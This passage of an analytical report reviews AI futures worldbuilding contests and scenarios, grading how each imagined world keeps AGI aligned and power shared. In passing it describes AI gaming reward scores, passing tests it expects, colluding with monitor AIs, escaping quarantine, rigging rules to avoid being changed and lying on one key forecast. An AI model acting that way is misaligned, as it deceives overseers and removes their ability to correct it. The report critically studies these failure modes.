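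So this world has kept AI safe so far mainly by keeping the most dangerous systems out of use. For those systems its answer counts as sidestepped. For the superintelligence that the project eventually hopes to build, the answer is delegated. Several teams pursue different strategies, attack one another's work and combine many methods in layers. Wagner named three of these methods in a single set of brackets:

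- **Myopic oracle wrappers.** An oracle is an AI that only answers questions, and a myopic one cares only about its current answer. It would have no reason to give a misleading answer today in order to gain power next year.
- **Adversarial AI pairs.** One AI looks for mistakes or deception in another's work.
- **Reward functions trained on human values.** The developers train a scoring system on people's judgements, then use its scores to train the AI.

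These approaches are reasonable to try, but each has a well-known difficulty. Nobody can easily confirm that an oracle has stopped caring about the future. Two AI systems might cooperate against the people who paired them. An AI trained on a score based on people's judgements may learn to score highly in ways those people would hate.

Combining several methods helps if they fail for different reasons, but an AI that expected inspection might get past all of them at once, as it might with the repeated tests in To Light. Wagner did not explain how the project would detect this. He hoped that, with luck, the methods would produce a limited superintelligence, not far above human ability, that could help with the next stage of research.

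"Peace Through Prophecy" is more honest for ending without a solution to alignment. The contest required AI to have stayed safe only until 2045, and Wagner's team claimed no more than that. A government could copy most of what the characters do, including the decision not to release AI that nobody knows how to align.

### Wagner's warning to his readers

Wagner, who had complained that other finalists didn't seem to know how hard alignment was, added a caution to his own entry, writing that nobody should use it or any other entry as a reason to believe that alignment would work itself out. He described the contest as an exercise in telling the most realistic story possible under unrealistic constraints. In his story humanity "lucks out" by accidentally starting a revolution in good government, and he did not expect the real world to be so lucky. He thought that even his capable and cooperative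 world might be more likely to fail than succeed if it had to design a safe superintelligence quickly.

Wagner thought the story could give people something to aim for. In the argument under the contest's announcement, he had compared unlikely futures to the business plan of a company that wants to build a private rocket, launch satellites and use the profits to colonise Mars. Such a plan once read like science fiction, but it told people what to work on next. The comparison fits the later parts of his story quite well, but it fits the beginning less well. The company's founder can decide to build the first rocket, whereas Wagner's revolution starts when Chinese officials automate some paperwork and get far more than they intended, so readers who wanted to follow his story would have to start on purpose what the officials started by accident.

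They would also have to start early. Wagner conceded that better government takes a long time and might be very helpful by 2070 but not by 2030, so he wanted other people to work on alignment at the same time. His fictional governments take 16 years to get from the first local reforms to the Delhi Accords, probably much longer than real ones have.

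## Five other prize-winning worlds and one outside the top eight

The researchers in Peace Through Prophecy keep their most advanced AI in secure laboratories until they know how to align it. In Hall of Mirrors, one of five worlds that won third prizes, a company does much the same with the only AGI in existence. People in the other four third-prize worlds use their most capable AI. People in David Wood's world, which finished outside the top eight, also use theirs and rely on a set of published principles for safety.

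### Hall of Mirrors: an AGI in quarantine

Michael Vassar, who planned most of this world, is a former president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the first organisations to work on alignment. Matija Franklin, a doctoral student in AI ethics, advised him on which ideas were too strange to include, and Bryce Hidysmith wrote the stories and music.

Their AGI, Siren, belongs to DeepMind. The company screens everyone who hears Siren's compositions and monitors them afterwards. It has also let Siren write books on a few carefully chosen subjects. Vassar told the Future of Life Institute that Siren, by design, has no wider effect on the world, because more than the tiniest influence would end the world almost immediately.

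Less general AI has changed nearly everything else. These systems are much broader than a chess program, and they are nearly as good as well-regarded experts at most tasks that society measures and grades. In theory they could replace all office workers, but people keep their jobs for political and personal reasons. They spend their days on office politics and recover with the help of AI therapists. Most people can't tell these systems from an AGI, which is partly why hardly anyone outside DeepMind tries to build an AGI.

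In Vassar's world, only Siren could do important original mathematics. Language models, which he considered narrow, now do some too, so deciding which systems to quarantine is harder than it was in his story.

Vassar thought a hopeful future with AGI definitely needed this kind of quarantine, unless people could make thousands of years' worth of philosophical progress in 20 years, which he found laughable. He thought they might manage it within a century, with help from AI and other technologies. Even a small yearly risk of escape adds up over a century. If Siren has a 2 percent chance of escaping each year, it has about a 10 percent chance of escaping within five years and an 87 percent chance within a hundred. To have an even chance of holding it for a century, DeepMind would have to keep the yearly risk below 0.7 percent.

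The music makes this harder, since Siren can influence people through anything they can hear or read. One of the entry's two stories is about producing a piece of this music, and the other is about listening to it. Vassar said they were meant to show how extremely unstable a world with even one AGI is. He thought people would eventually need a more permanent solution than keeping Siren's interests narrow and stopping the public from noticing it.

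His best guess was that AGI would arrive more slowly than in his story, and that humanity would survive for that reason. He called it "extremely contrived" for AGI to develop even this fast and for people to handle it carefully enough to have more than a fraction of a percent chance of survival. He also thought it more than 70 percent likely, and maybe more than 80 percent, that the society in the story would fall apart well before it reached the state he described. If it did get there, he expected it to last a long time, provided Siren stayed locked up.

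Vassar accepted that his world needed several pieces of surprising good luck, but he tried to avoid any with a probability below about 10 percent. The world as a whole can still be very unlikely, because three independent pieces of luck at 10 percent each have a combined chance of one in a thousand.

Most governments in this world have lost much of their power. Microsoft, Amazon, Tesla and Walmart are practically the only American organisations that can still coordinate anything at scale, and elected politicians get things done by influencing their supporters instead of passing laws. Cryptocurrency hides wealth so well that kidnapping rings keep some of the best records of who is rich, and startups buy these records to find investors. China still has a working state, which uses machines to watch people constantly and help them express gratitude to their parents.

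*FLI podcast series, "Imagine A World", about aspirational futures with AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the problem of how such a society could ever act together wisely enough to align and release a superintelligent AI. Vassar's team did not solve this, and the quarantine only postpones it. The entry's label on alignment is "sidestepped". On power, the closest label is "assumed", since DeepMind keeps sole possession of Siren mainly because other people don't understand what it is, and a government that did understand would have an excellent reason to take it.

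### Digital Nations: AGI raised in nurseries

Conrad Whitaker, Tracey Kamande and Dexter Findley created Digital Nations while living in Kenya. In their world, language models stall before they reach human creativity. Whitaker's test for creativity was whether an AI given everything people had written up to 1905 would come up with general relativity. The AIs that could pass it are "digital persons", which run on a new kind of computer that combines memory with processing and copies the structure of the human brain. Whitaker said he wouldn't bet on this design, but the team had needed some invention or other.

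In this world, people raise digital persons in digital nurseries instead of training them on data. In one of the team's stories, an AGI explains that it grew up with "constant positive human interaction, just like a biological human infant". The team told IEEE Spectrum that digital persons would not see themselves as separate from humans and would have a human-like capacity for moral knowledge. According to the magazine's article, *World Builders Put Happy Face On Superintelligent AI*, this means digital persons would see the problem with turning everybody into paperclips.

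In the team's interview with the Future of Life Institute, Whitaker said the upbringing had to be liberal, though he described this approach as a bet. He thought people correct their mistakes best through open disagreement, and that children who grow up under strict control want to rebel, which would be dangerous in an AI. The characters in the story have tried several methods, and highly controlling nurseries produced stunted or even suicidal digital persons.

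### Whether a good upbringing explains good values

A family can raise a baby and a kitten with the same kindness, but only the baby will grow up to keep promises. Babies are born ready to copy people, to want their approval and, fairly soon, to mind when they are upset. Parents don't create these tendencies, but they can turn them into good values. An AI without them might learn everything its carers taught it about kindness without becoming kind, as a historian can learn about a religion without believing in it.

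The team's answer was that digital persons copy the human brain and so might have human tendencies too. The strength of this answer depends on how exact the copy is. A very exact copy would probably include the wish for approval, along with jealousy, cruelty and a talent for self-deception. A looser copy might use the brain's general layout and learn quickly without caring about anyone. The team did not say which kind the developers made, or how they checked.

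The nurseries could help with checking, because researchers can compare upbringings there more carefully than anyone could with human children. The podcast's host asked what would happen if a comparison showed that a strict, oppressive upbringing worked best. Whitaker said he would try to understand where he had been wrong, though he found such a result hard to believe. But the comparisons depend on researchers recognising success, and a digital person that had learned to please its carers would look much like one that shared their values. Yass, who wrote To Light, had the same worry about AI that scores well in training whatever its goals are.

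Suppose the copy is exact and a liberal upbringing gives 99 percent of digital persons good values. With more than 1,000 digital persons by 2045, about ten would turn out badly. The chance that none would is around 0.004 percent. A human town of 1,000 can cope with ten people who have bad values, because ten people cannot overpower the other 990. This world's safety therefore depends less on the average upbringing than on how powerful a single digital person can become.

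In the entry, digital persons are reluctant to upgrade themselves quickly because a sudden change threatens their sense of self, and thinking too fast gives them something like anxiety. Whitaker compared this feeling to a panic attack brought on by a mind-altering drug. These limits probably do more to keep people safe than the nurseries, since they would slow down a badly raised digital person as well as a kind one.

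However, the team added the limits to make the plot work. Whitaker said they had to find something to reduce the risk of a "runaway computation explosion", and they chose anxiety. A real developer would have to build the anxiety in and keep it there, and a competitor could leave it out and have a faster worker. If fast thinking is instead unpleasant for every possible AGI, that is a background condition and the entry is in easy mode.

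A good upbringing can explain how a mind with roughly human instincts comes to have good values, but Digital Nations assumes the instincts, so its alignment label is "assumed". Its answer is still more useful than saying that AI turned out to be kind, because readers can see what is missing. A team that described how developers copied the human concern for others, and how they knew the copying had worked, would have explained much of how the AI came to have good values.

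### Who governs a nation without land

Tonga is the first digital nation in this world. Rising seas force most Tongans to leave, and the United Nations recognises their country as a state without land that can issue passports and its own currency. Other online communities then seek the same recognition, and people can join several and leave when they like. Less than a year after the contest's winners were announced, Tuvalu, another Pacific island country, revealed plans to become a digital nation. The team had not heard of any such plans when it wrote its entry.

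Some digital persons start their own nations. In the team's video, Kamande plays one called Mama Akili, who invites people to join her nation. Whitaker stressed that Mama Akili persuades people and doesn't force them. Members who can leave easily have real protection against a bad leader. People in ordinary countries often lack that protection, because emigrating is much harder than closing an account.

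This protection works only if members can tell that something is wrong. A leader far better at arguing than they are could persuade them to stay, and they would sincerely say they had chosen to. The team hoped that digital persons would advance moral knowledge as well as science, perhaps by finding a third option in dilemmas where people see only two bad ones. That would make it even harder for citizens to know whether their leader was wiser than they were or just more convincing.

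Existing countries also still have the land, the police and the data centres. The entry explains how power could move away from governments and why people might accept it, so its treatment of ordinary political power counts as explained. It assumes that the new leaders will not misuse their power, which again depends on how they were raised.

### Crossing Points: costly AGI and inclusive design

Five people, most of whom study how people use technology, created Crossing Points. The host of the Future of Life Institute's podcast called it a third-place winner.

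The AGIs in this world are so large and expensive that few people deal with them directly. Governments and companies use most of them, and a United Nations consortium regulates this use. The United States and the European Union have AGI "oracles" that help predict the results of policies, and other AGIs debate philosophy on television. In the team's interview with the Future of Life Institute, Vanessa Hanschke, who studies responsible AI, said that people wrongly imagine AI as something that lives in the cloud and works by magic. She said ChatGPT had apparently cost $100 million to train and was nowhere close to AGI, so she expected an AGI to cost far more.

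High costs would make AGI easier to regulate, since inspectors can watch a few large data centres more easily than a million laptops. But computing usually gets cheaper. If an AGI costs $1 billion a year to run in 2040 and the cost halves every year, it will cost about $31 million in 2045 and $1 million in 2050. Unless costs stopped falling, the consortium would have to learn to regulate thousands of owners within a few years of learning to regulate a handful. How quickly costs fall is largely a background condition.

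The team focused mostly on designing simpler tools. In one of its stories, an Indonesian grandfather has an extremely advanced AI healthcare system that still doesn't understand his dialect. Elaine Czech, who works with older people, including people with dementia, said that designers often think about accessibility only after they have built a product. She and Hanschke recommended participatory design, in which a product's future users help design it. They wanted companies to pay these users properly rather than give them a £5 voucher for a shop they have never visited.

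They also wanted designers to learn from opposition. Their world contains a sometimes violent group that rejects most technology and lives off the grid. Its members rightly complain that nobody can easily travel or shop without giving up personal data, and other people take this complaint seriously despite the group's appalling methods. Hanschke said developers sometimes ask her whether their product is ethical yet. She thought making a product ethical was never finished, because people's needs and their understanding of those needs change.

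Inclusive design is a good way to find out what people want, which is part of the alignment problem. A company that asked only young engineers in California would not learn about the grandfather's dialect. Inclusive design is also good at finding failures that users can notice, such as the machine misunderstanding the grandfather. But he has no way to know whether his government's oracle has slanted its forecasts, and adding him to the design team would not help much. Inclusive design needs an AI that responds honestly to what people tell it, and the team did not explain how anyone had built an AGI like that.

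On alignment, then, the entry delegates to the UN consortium, whose work is easier than it might have been because AGI is expensive.

One of the AGIs decides where the world should keep its stockpiles and run its trade routes, to reduce tension between countries. Control of that AGI soon becomes worth fighting over. The AGI anticipates this and creates a virtual war space, where countries compete for shares that let them decide how to update it. Nicol Ogston, a British civil servant, came up with this idea. His teammates compared it to sports betting, the board game Risk and the Olympics.

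They thought people were naturally aggressive and that giving aggression a harmless outlet would be better than trying to change human nature. That seems sensible when little is at stake, but here the winners gain influence over a system that places supplies for the whole world. A country that loses the virtual war but has a strong real army may fight the real war, unless it expects to lose that too. The team would need to explain why losers would accept the result, as they usually do in elections, where they keep most of what they had and get another chance in a few years.

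The AGI in Crossing Points also designed the contest that determines who may change it. An AGI with the goal of staying unchanged could choose rules under which no country ever won enough shares to alter it. Similarly, an AI in Core Central creates the UN agency that oversees it. Crossing Points describes a procedure for sharing control, so its answer on power counts as explained, but the procedure works only if the AGI is already trustworthy.

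### AI for the People: a shared body and lawmakers chosen by lot

Chi Rainer Bornfree, a writer and activist, created AI for the People with Occupy Wall Street co-founder Micah White and the illustrator J.R. Harris. The world's AI systems run partly on servers in the orbiting Global AI Lab and partly on brain implants. One application, Lorax, translates what animals communicate, so a person can blink and hear a dog's bark in English. Another lets people feel some of what someone else feels. Bornfree called the discovery that humans could understand animals a Copernican moment, because humans stop thinking of themselves as the centre of the intelligent universe.

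The entry's safety answer is to embed AI in a living body. In the Future of Life Institute's interview, Bornfree credited Elon Musk with the idea behind it. People can live only within a narrow range of temperatures, while AI could probably survive much greater warming and so has less reason to care about the climate. An AI that lives partly inside people would share their interest in keeping the planet habitable.

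The interviewer asked why such an AI would not regard the servers in orbit as its real home. Bornfree replied that it would gain new kinds of information from a body's senses and would probably enjoy them, as humans do. But an AI could want to keep human senses working without caring about the people who have them. A dairy farmer depends on cows and takes care to keep them alive, but the cows have no say in how they live. Bornfree mentioned the novel *The Sparrow*, in which visitors to another planet befriend a gentle species and then discover that a second species farms it for food and so has a strong interest in its survival.

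The orbital servers weaken the argument further. If the AI can carry on without bodies, people's deaths would deprive it of a source of information but would not kill it. It might also get the same information from cameras and artificial skin. The entry would be more convincing if the AI could run only on living brains, though people might then worry about what it would do to get more brains.

Bornfree expected serious problems to remain and thought humanity needed a passing grade on safe AI, not an A+. It said the biggest challenges in every part of this world "are not technical. They're human." That is wrong about alignment, though it fairly describes many problems with new technology. Even if people cooperated perfectly and wanted the same thing, they would still need to know how to make an AI want it. This report labels the entry's alignment "assumed" because the entry takes for granted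 that they would know how, or that the AI's enjoyment of human senses would be enough.

Bornfree's second idea was that worldbuilding itself could affect AI safety. Developers train language models on existing writing, which includes plenty of stories about AI destroying the world. A model that produces the likeliest continuation might therefore act out an apocalypse because people have written so many. If so, publishing hopeful stories could make AI slightly safer, even without workable plans in them. Researchers could test this by training models on different collections of stories, but a model trained on stories about kind AI may only have learned to imitate it.

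The team was much more specific about political power. In its world, the United States and the United Kingdom choose lawmakers at random, a method called sortition. Many countries already use it for juries, and ancient Athens used it for much of its government. The panels of lawmakers hear from experts before they decide. Random selection gives a fairly representative group. In a population that is half women, a panel of 100 has less than a 2 percent chance of including fewer than 40 women. But small minorities can be left out, and a group that makes up 1 percent of the population has about a 37 percent chance of having nobody on the panel.

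The interviewer raised the objection that specialists should decide specialised questions. Bornfree traced it to Plato, who thought that a city should not let just anybody build its ships, and answered that politics has no single right method, as shipbuilding may, and that people learn political skills by using them. This is a good answer for questions such as how much a country should spend on schools, but a weaker one for whether a particular AI is deceiving its makers, because that question has a right answer and most people on the panel could not work it out. They would have to rely on experts, and the interviewer suggested that AI could help choose the information they receive. Bornfree agreed, provided that it invented fewer facts than the AI of 2023. An AI that chose the evidence about its own honesty would greatly influence what the panel decided.

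The Global AI Lab is in orbit so that it belongs to no single country. Bornfree modeled the lab on the International Space Station, but each partner in the station keeps legal control over the parts it supplied, and astronauts can reach the station only on rockets launched from the ground. A lab in space would also need governments to agree on who could send it instructions or switch it off.

The team also imagined Our Time, a social network that anonymous hackers design to encourage empathy. Users can sell their own data for what amounts to a basic income. Asked how the company would make money, Bornfree said, "I'm not sure." The entry explains how citizens could share political power, but it gives the lab control of the AI and doesn't say how the lab makes decisions.

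### Computing Counsel: AI advisers and rival firms

Computing Counsel is by a machine learning expert, a mechanical engineer and a biological anthropologist. The Future of Life Institute's notes describe a world in which advertisers compete with tools that filter out advertising, until this competition destroys the internet as people know it. AI-generated art becomes so personal that some people are addicted to it, while others boycott media technology altogether. New AI systems give people better data and advice, and people eventually have genuine relationships with them.

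Competition between companies achieves much of what governments do in the other worlds. Firms try to redistribute their competitors' wealth to their own customers. To see why this might happen, suppose ten large companies each have $10 billion in excess profits, and a government asks them all about a plan to tax one company's excess profits and share the money among the public. Nine companies gain popularity by supporting the plan, and only one loses money. If the government repeats this for each company in turn, every tax has nine supporters, and the public ends up with $100 billion.

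The companies would all have been better off agreeing to oppose every tax. Businesses have often made such agreements, especially when there are few of them, so the mechanism works only if their rivalry stays stronger than their shared interest. It also needs a government that can collect the money. Still, it gives powerful companies a selfish reason to limit one another's power, which many hopeful futures lack. The answer on power counts as explained, at least for wealth.

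The institute's notes don't describe what keeps the advisers safe, so they aren't enough to label how this world handles alignment. Competition could help with some kinds of bad advice. A customer whose adviser recommends an overpriced washing machine can compare prices and change advisers. Advice on whether to change career or trust a politician is much harder to judge, because she might not know for years whether it was good and would never see how the alternative turned out. Until then, the most successful adviser may be the one people most enjoy listening to. This world's addictive art shows how a company can give customers what they choose without doing them any good.

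### David Wood's world: safety by published principles

David Wood published his answers, timeline and two stories on his blog, dw2 (2022), in *Timeline to 2045*. In his world, the last prominent sceptic accepts in 2036 that AGI exists. Two years later, the AGI raises its own IQ a hundredfold, far beyond what human observers can understand, though it produces educational material to help them follow its ideas.

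Wood attributed its safety to a Global AGI safety project built around the Singularity Principles, which first appeared in his 2021 book *Vital Foresight*. The principles have four parts:

- People should consider in advance what outcomes they want from a technology.
- They should analyse which characteristics a solution ought to have.
- They should analyse how to make sure that development is responsible.
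- They should keep improving the principles and find ways to get people to follow them.

Support for the principles grows as people around the world realise that powerful AI could cause a catastrophe even if everyone involved means well. Even bitter ideological enemies meet regularly to review their progress.

Engineers can use a principle to decide what to work on, but they need to add several things to turn it into a mechanism. A theatre might adopt the principle that audiences should be able to leave quickly in a fire. To make that useful, somebody has to work out how many people can get through a door in a minute, set a minimum exit width that lets everyone out quickly, send an inspector to measure the exits, and close theatres that fail.

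In Wood's entry, a group of democracies called the D40 operates a "trustable monitoring system" from 2032, in which narrow AIs use pervasive surveillance to watch for weapons of mass destruction and other violations. The public distrusts the system until cryptographic demonstrations show that it gives nobody an improper advantage. In 2034 the group, now the D90, agrees to impose the principles vigorously, and it uses sanctions to shut down anyone who tries to get around them.

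The story tells researchers to analyse which characteristics a safe AGI should have. That is a sensible instruction, but the story depends on their having found the answer, and it gives no specifics. Inspectors can find an illegal data centre from its electricity use, but they can't tell from that whether the AI inside wants what people want. Cryptography can help show that the monitoring software ran as written, but not that it was designed to look for the right thing.

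People in this world have also given up the right to experiment with technology before a full safety analysis is complete. The AGI's hundredfold improvement in 2038 would be the hardest test of that rule, because somebody would have had to analyse a system that no human could understand. Wood's timeline doesn't mention any such analysis. A year earlier, the AGI had convincingly explained that it was not sentient, which suggests people were already relying on its own account of itself. The principles therefore do not amount to a mechanism for alignment, and the entry's answer counts as delegated to the Global AGI safety project.

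One principle is specific enough to test. From the late 2020s, developers program every advanced AI never to seize or manipulate resources that belong to another AI. This prevents the strongest system from taking over the rest by force. But the AIs start trading services, and by the 2040s they are so entangled that people just call them "the AGI". No AI has broken the rule, but the world has still ended up with one dominant system. This shows how an AI could follow a principle exactly while defeating much of its purpose, although Wood did not present it as a failure.

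His account of how countries come to cooperate is more detailed. A cyberwar between Iran and Israel, an exchange of missiles in Korea and a cyber battle over Taiwan frighten governments into stronger commitments. As Kokotajlo warned, writers can easily assume disasters that are big enough for people to learn from but small enough to survive. The missile exchange also brings down North Korea's government, one of those most likely to ignore sanctions.

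Other obstacles disappear in much the same way. Russia's president falls from power in 2026, and China becomes more democratic in the mid-2030s because AI has improved public debate. The share of people living in full democracies rises from 6.4 percent in 2023 to 35.7 percent in 2032 and 100 percent in 2041. An alliance of democracies can enforce its rules much more easily if no country is outside it. Wood's answer on arms races counts as explained because he described who cooperates, what frightens them into it and how they punish cheating, but it depends on a lot of political luck.

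Inside each country, elected politicians keep the final say. The European Union has a "house of AI" that reviews proposed laws and explains the amendments it suggests. Politicians accept more of these over time, but never uncritically. The AGI has much more direct power over daily life. *A day in the life of Asimov, 2045* (Wood, 2022) describes compulsory training sessions that the AGI runs for everyone over three. From age ten, people attend for at least seven hours a day on 72 days a year. Those who stay away or do worse than expected gradually lose privileges. They travel more slowly, get less time in the newest virtual worlds and eat slightly less tasty food.

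People in the story love the training, and part of it is a sensible precaution. Asimov, the main character, has to light a fire with twigs and cook a meal without modern technology, in case the AGI stops working or disappears. Hardly any other entries consider how people would manage without their AI. But the AGI also teaches the lessons, decides who has done badly and punishes them, and the story mentions nobody Asimov could appeal to. According to the timeline, only 0.1 percent of people opposed AGI in 2038, the year before it set up the training. Wood's answer on who controls the AGI is therefore an assumption, because people are free only as long as the AGI wants them to be.

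## Existential Hope and other contests since 2022

The Future of Life Institute required David Wood and the eight top winners to include AGI in their worlds, so each had to say something about how people lived with it. Most later contests had no such requirement.

The Foresight Institute has probably done the most to continue this kind of work, through its Existential Hope programme. Allison Duettmann, the institute's president, and Beatrice Erkers, who runs the programme, collect scenarios that are positive but possible. According to the notes for the institute's podcast episode *Worldbuilding for a Hopeful AI Future*, they hope that more people will commit to building a better future once they can picture one, and they want to map the main obstacles.

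### A free course about 2035

The episode was about a free worldbuilding course Foresight made with the Future of Life Institute. The course takes about an hour and a half, according to Existential Hope's *AI Futures Worldbuilding Course* page. The guest lecturers include Aguirre, AI policy researcher Helen Toner, and Gary Ackerman, who talks about red teaming, or attacking a plan to find its weaknesses. On LessWrong, Foresight told readers who already worried about AI that the course probably wouldn't teach them new concepts, but that they might like to share it.

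Students build a world set in 2035. Existential Hope tells them that AI is still a tool, but automation has badly disrupted office work, regulation hasn't kept up, and many people are losing out. This premise is more pessimistic about the economy than the 2022 ground rules, but more optimistic about control of AI.

| | 2022 contest | 2035 course |
|---|---|---|
| AI in the world | AGI for at least five years | A powerful tool under human direction |
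| Safety | Entrants explain how people kept AGI safe | No question |
| Arms races | Entrants explain how the world avoided them | No question |
| Government | Who makes national decisions, and how AI changed that | One mechanism that upholds at least two of the student's values |
| Timeline | At least two events for every year | What happened in 2030 and 2033, and what marked success in 2035 |
| Self-criticism | No question | Two questions about what might be too easy or idealistic |

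Students can complete all 30 items on the worksheet without saying how anyone kept AI safe. For example, a student who imagines an AI tutor in every village has to say who developed it and what unintended consequences followed, but doesn't have to explain why it teaches what the parents want.

A student who simply accepts the starting point has written a world whose alignment label is "assumed". To change the label to "sidestepped", the student would have to add that people chose to keep AI a tool and explain how they did it. AI agents are already in wide use, so somebody would have had to stop that trend by 2035.

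Beginners can't be expected to solve alignment in an afternoon, but a course is a much better place than a contest to follow Kokotajlo's suggestion of explaining the problem before asking people to write. The two self-critical questions are already a step towards the warning he wanted. Foresight could also ask what would have to be true for AI to stay under human direction until 2035.

In February 2024, participants in a Foresight hackathon in San Francisco looked for institutions that could make the development of transformative AI safe, according to the Future of Life Institute.

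### The 2026 challenge and the gallery of worlds

People who finished the course could enter their worlds in the AI Futures Challenge, which offered $10,000 in prizes in 2026. Existential Hope offered $5,000 for the best overall world and $1,000 each for the best visuals, transformative technology, transformed sector and institution, and for the most inspiring vision. Entrants had to be at least 16 and could use AI tools.

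The judges looked for imagination, ambition grounded in reality, coherence and hopefulness. None of these criteria is about safety. However, ambition grounded in reality required a path that readers could trace from today, so a strict judge could have marked down an entry for not explaining why its AI was safe. A sixth $1,000 prize for the best account of how people kept AI under control would have been a cheap improvement.

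Foresight publishes all the submissions in an online gallery. Its first page shows eight worlds, one of which is marked in its title as not a real submission. Among the other seven, Equilibrium combines human care with "flawless artificial intelligence" in medicine, and addresses alignment only through the word "flawless". In Promptopia 2035, AI exists mainly as tools. The Open Horizon Network describes a world that has moved on from centralised corporate technology, as does The Dawn of the Living Council, where open-source AI has replaced it.

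Seven one-sentence summaries are a small sample, but they fit Wagner's impression that the 2022 finalists worried much more about giant corporations than about misaligned AI. Open-source AI can reduce corporate control while making misalignment harder to contain, because once anybody can download a model, no company controls it and nobody can recall it if it turns out to be dangerous.

### Cities of Orare and Rising Choir

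Foresight has also run a challenge set in 2045, the same year in which the Future of Life Institute's contest was set. The winning world was Cities of Orare. According to the Foresight Institute's *Existential Hope Worldbuilding*, an interview with the world's creators, people there use AI-powered prediction markets called Orare to make policy and distribute wealth. The markets spread across Africa and the rest of the world, government becomes more decentralised, and people grow healthier and richer.

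Prediction markets also play a large part in Peace Through Prophecy, where they mainly help governments notice that AI is dangerous. In Cities of Orare, AI improves the markets, so the AI's honesty matters more.

Betting gives people some check on the AI's honesty. An AI that misleads them about next month's rainfall loses money, and anyone can count its losses. But suppose it answers 10,000 questions and lies only about whether it is safe to put an AI in charge of the water supply. Its record is still 99.99 percent accurate, and people may trust that answer because of the other 9,999. Foresight's summary describes the benefits of the markets but doesn't explain what keeps the AI honest in such cases, so the alignment label is "assumed".

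The label for power is "delegated" because the markets are supposed to spread decision-making, with no explanation of who controls them. If 200 cities each have their own market but all use one company's forecasting model, they could all make the same mistake on the same day, and the company could influence policy in every city.

The runner-up, Rising Choir, has a humanoid robot in every household. The *Existential Hope Worldbuilding* episode about this world also describes cheap solar energy and a system called V.O.I.C.E., which helps people take part in democracy and feel included.

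If each of the world's roughly two billion households had a robot, and one robot in a million hurt somebody on a given day, there would be about 2,000 accidents a day. This would be terrible but manageable, since investigators could study each accident and manufacturers could fix the fault. A software update that gave every robot the same bad goal would be far worse, because people would have no working robots to help them deal with the broken ones. The summary includes nothing to prevent this, so alignment is again "assumed".

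V.O.I.C.E. fits the label "delegated" on power. Citizens may have a say on schools, taxes and energy, but whoever can update the robots has something like a soldier in every home. This world would be much safer if citizens had to approve the updates and each household could switch off its own robot.

### Tool AI: getting the benefits without AGI

In August 2025 the Foresight Institute published *AI Pathways*, a more careful case for leaving AGI out. Erkers and Linda Petrini interviewed experts and wrote two scenarios, which *AI Pathways* presents as plausible futures to test ideas against. Each scenario had 13 named contributors, though Foresight stressed that none had endorsed it.

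In the Tool AI scenario, people develop powerful systems with limited ability to act on their own, hoping to get many of the benefits of AGI. A tool might suggest 100 molecules that could treat a disease and leave a chemist to choose among them, whereas an agent with the same knowledge might order the ingredients, book a laboratory and start the tests.

This scenario is classed as "sidestepped" on alignment, since its world never builds the dangerous AI. The hard part is keeping it that way, because a programmer can often turn a tool into an agent by writing a short program that carries out the tool's suggestions and feeds back the results. Governments would therefore have to control what customers do with the tools as well as what companies train. Customers would have a strong reason to get round the rules because an agent, unlike a tool, can work through the night without waiting for a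 chemist.

One reader of the Foresight Institute's launch post doubted that a ban on AI agents had much support. Nearly every expert interviewed for the scenario reportedly preferred Tool AI, at least in the near term. In the reader's own survey on the Effective Altruism Forum, only one person in 39 voted to ban AI agents, though the reader conceded that the question implied a permanent ban. Foresight replied that the experts mostly saw Tool AI as an interim solution, and that people could still develop AGI later, once society had adjusted to the tools and was better prepared.

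That makes Tool AI easier to defend, and more like Wagner's Delhi Accords or the ten-year delay in *AI 2040*. But it then needs a plan for using the time. Tools could help, for example by finding errors in alignment research, but somebody would have to decide when the research was good enough to let AGI go ahead. The companies most eager to build AGI would have a large stake in that decision.

The scenario is more specific about money. Public funds own shares in AI infrastructure, robot fleets and automated factories, and pay dividends to citizens. The same reader liked this because people who can no longer earn a wage could keep some influence as owners. They might keep less than the reader hoped, since pension fund members together own many shares but the fund's managers usually cast the votes. Tool AI explains more clearly how people could share the income from AI than how they could share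 control.

### d/acc: many small defences

The other scenario is about d/acc, short for decentralised, democratic and defensive acceleration. Its supporters want to speed up technologies that protect people, and to spread them widely instead of leaving them to a central authority. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, was a contributor.

Foresight worked out some of this in practical detail. Towns build small electricity grids that make money in normal times by storing and selling power, and that can disconnect from the national grid when it fails. Local container farms supplement the food supply. Foresight admitted that rich towns could afford several days of backup power while poorer ones stayed vulnerable.

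The reader who had doubted the support for Tool AI objected that batteries are far too expensive to store several days of power and that growing food under artificial light is very inefficient. An engineer can answer both objections with figures or change the design, so the scenario is a good example of an explained answer, at least about how communities could depend less on the centre.

Small defences work best when the damage stays small. If an AI attacks 1,000 towns and each has a 99 percent chance of stopping it, about ten will fall. If the attack targets electricity, those ten lose power and the other 990 can send help. But if it is a laboratory-made virus, ten infected towns may be enough to start a pandemic. So the safety of this world depends heavily on the background condition that defending against advanced AI is easier than attacking with it. The closest label for its handling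 of alignment is "assumed".

The two pathways are also awkward to combine, since stopping everyone from building AGI requires a strong authority, which d/acc is meant to avoid depending on. Erkers discussed ways to combine them on the Future of Life Institute's podcast, as well as the trade-offs between safety and speed. One option would be a narrow international rule about the largest computing clusters that leaves nearly everything else to local communities.

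Foresight worked with Metaculus to turn milestones from both scenarios into forecasting questions, and offered $5,000 for the best comments on them. Other worldbuilders could easily copy this. The questions stay open until 2030, so readers can find out fairly soon whether the world is moving towards either scenario, while readers of To Light have to wait until 2045.

### Television pilots, memes and short stories

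Some contests had little room for an explanation of how the world had improved, or didn't ask for one. Blue Sky, a television contest that the Future of Life Institute backed in 2022, did ask. Hollywood, Health & Society ran it with the institute and the Writers Guild of America East. According to Jones, writers had to show viewers along the way how the world had reached its happy state. But beneficial AI was only one of several themes, alongside racial equity, climate change and peace, so a writer could focus on how people had stopped burning coal rather than on AI.

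The Foresight Institute offered a $10,000 meme prize for a scientifically grounded picture of a good future that would spread as easily as frightening ones. Its suggested subjects included clean energy, an end to poverty and infectious disease, and effective global coordination, but not aligned AI.

A meme is too short for a safety plan, but it can explain how an outcome could happen. The paperclip maximizer, which Foresight listed among the gloomy examples, became popular partly because it shows how an AI could destroy people without hating them, by pursuing a harmless-sounding goal. A hopeful meme about AI would be most useful if it explained one reason AI could turn out well just as memorably.

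The Protopian Prize, for short stories, came closer to what Kokotajlo had wanted from the 2022 contest. Kevin Kelly, one of its judges, coined the word "protopian" for a future that keeps getting slightly better without becoming perfect. In *Write the story of humanity's future*, the organisers asked for stories about people who meet obstacles and make real change. That encourages writers to show change coming from people's actions instead of luck, although they can still make the obstacles easier than the real ones.

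### The Future Vision XPRIZE

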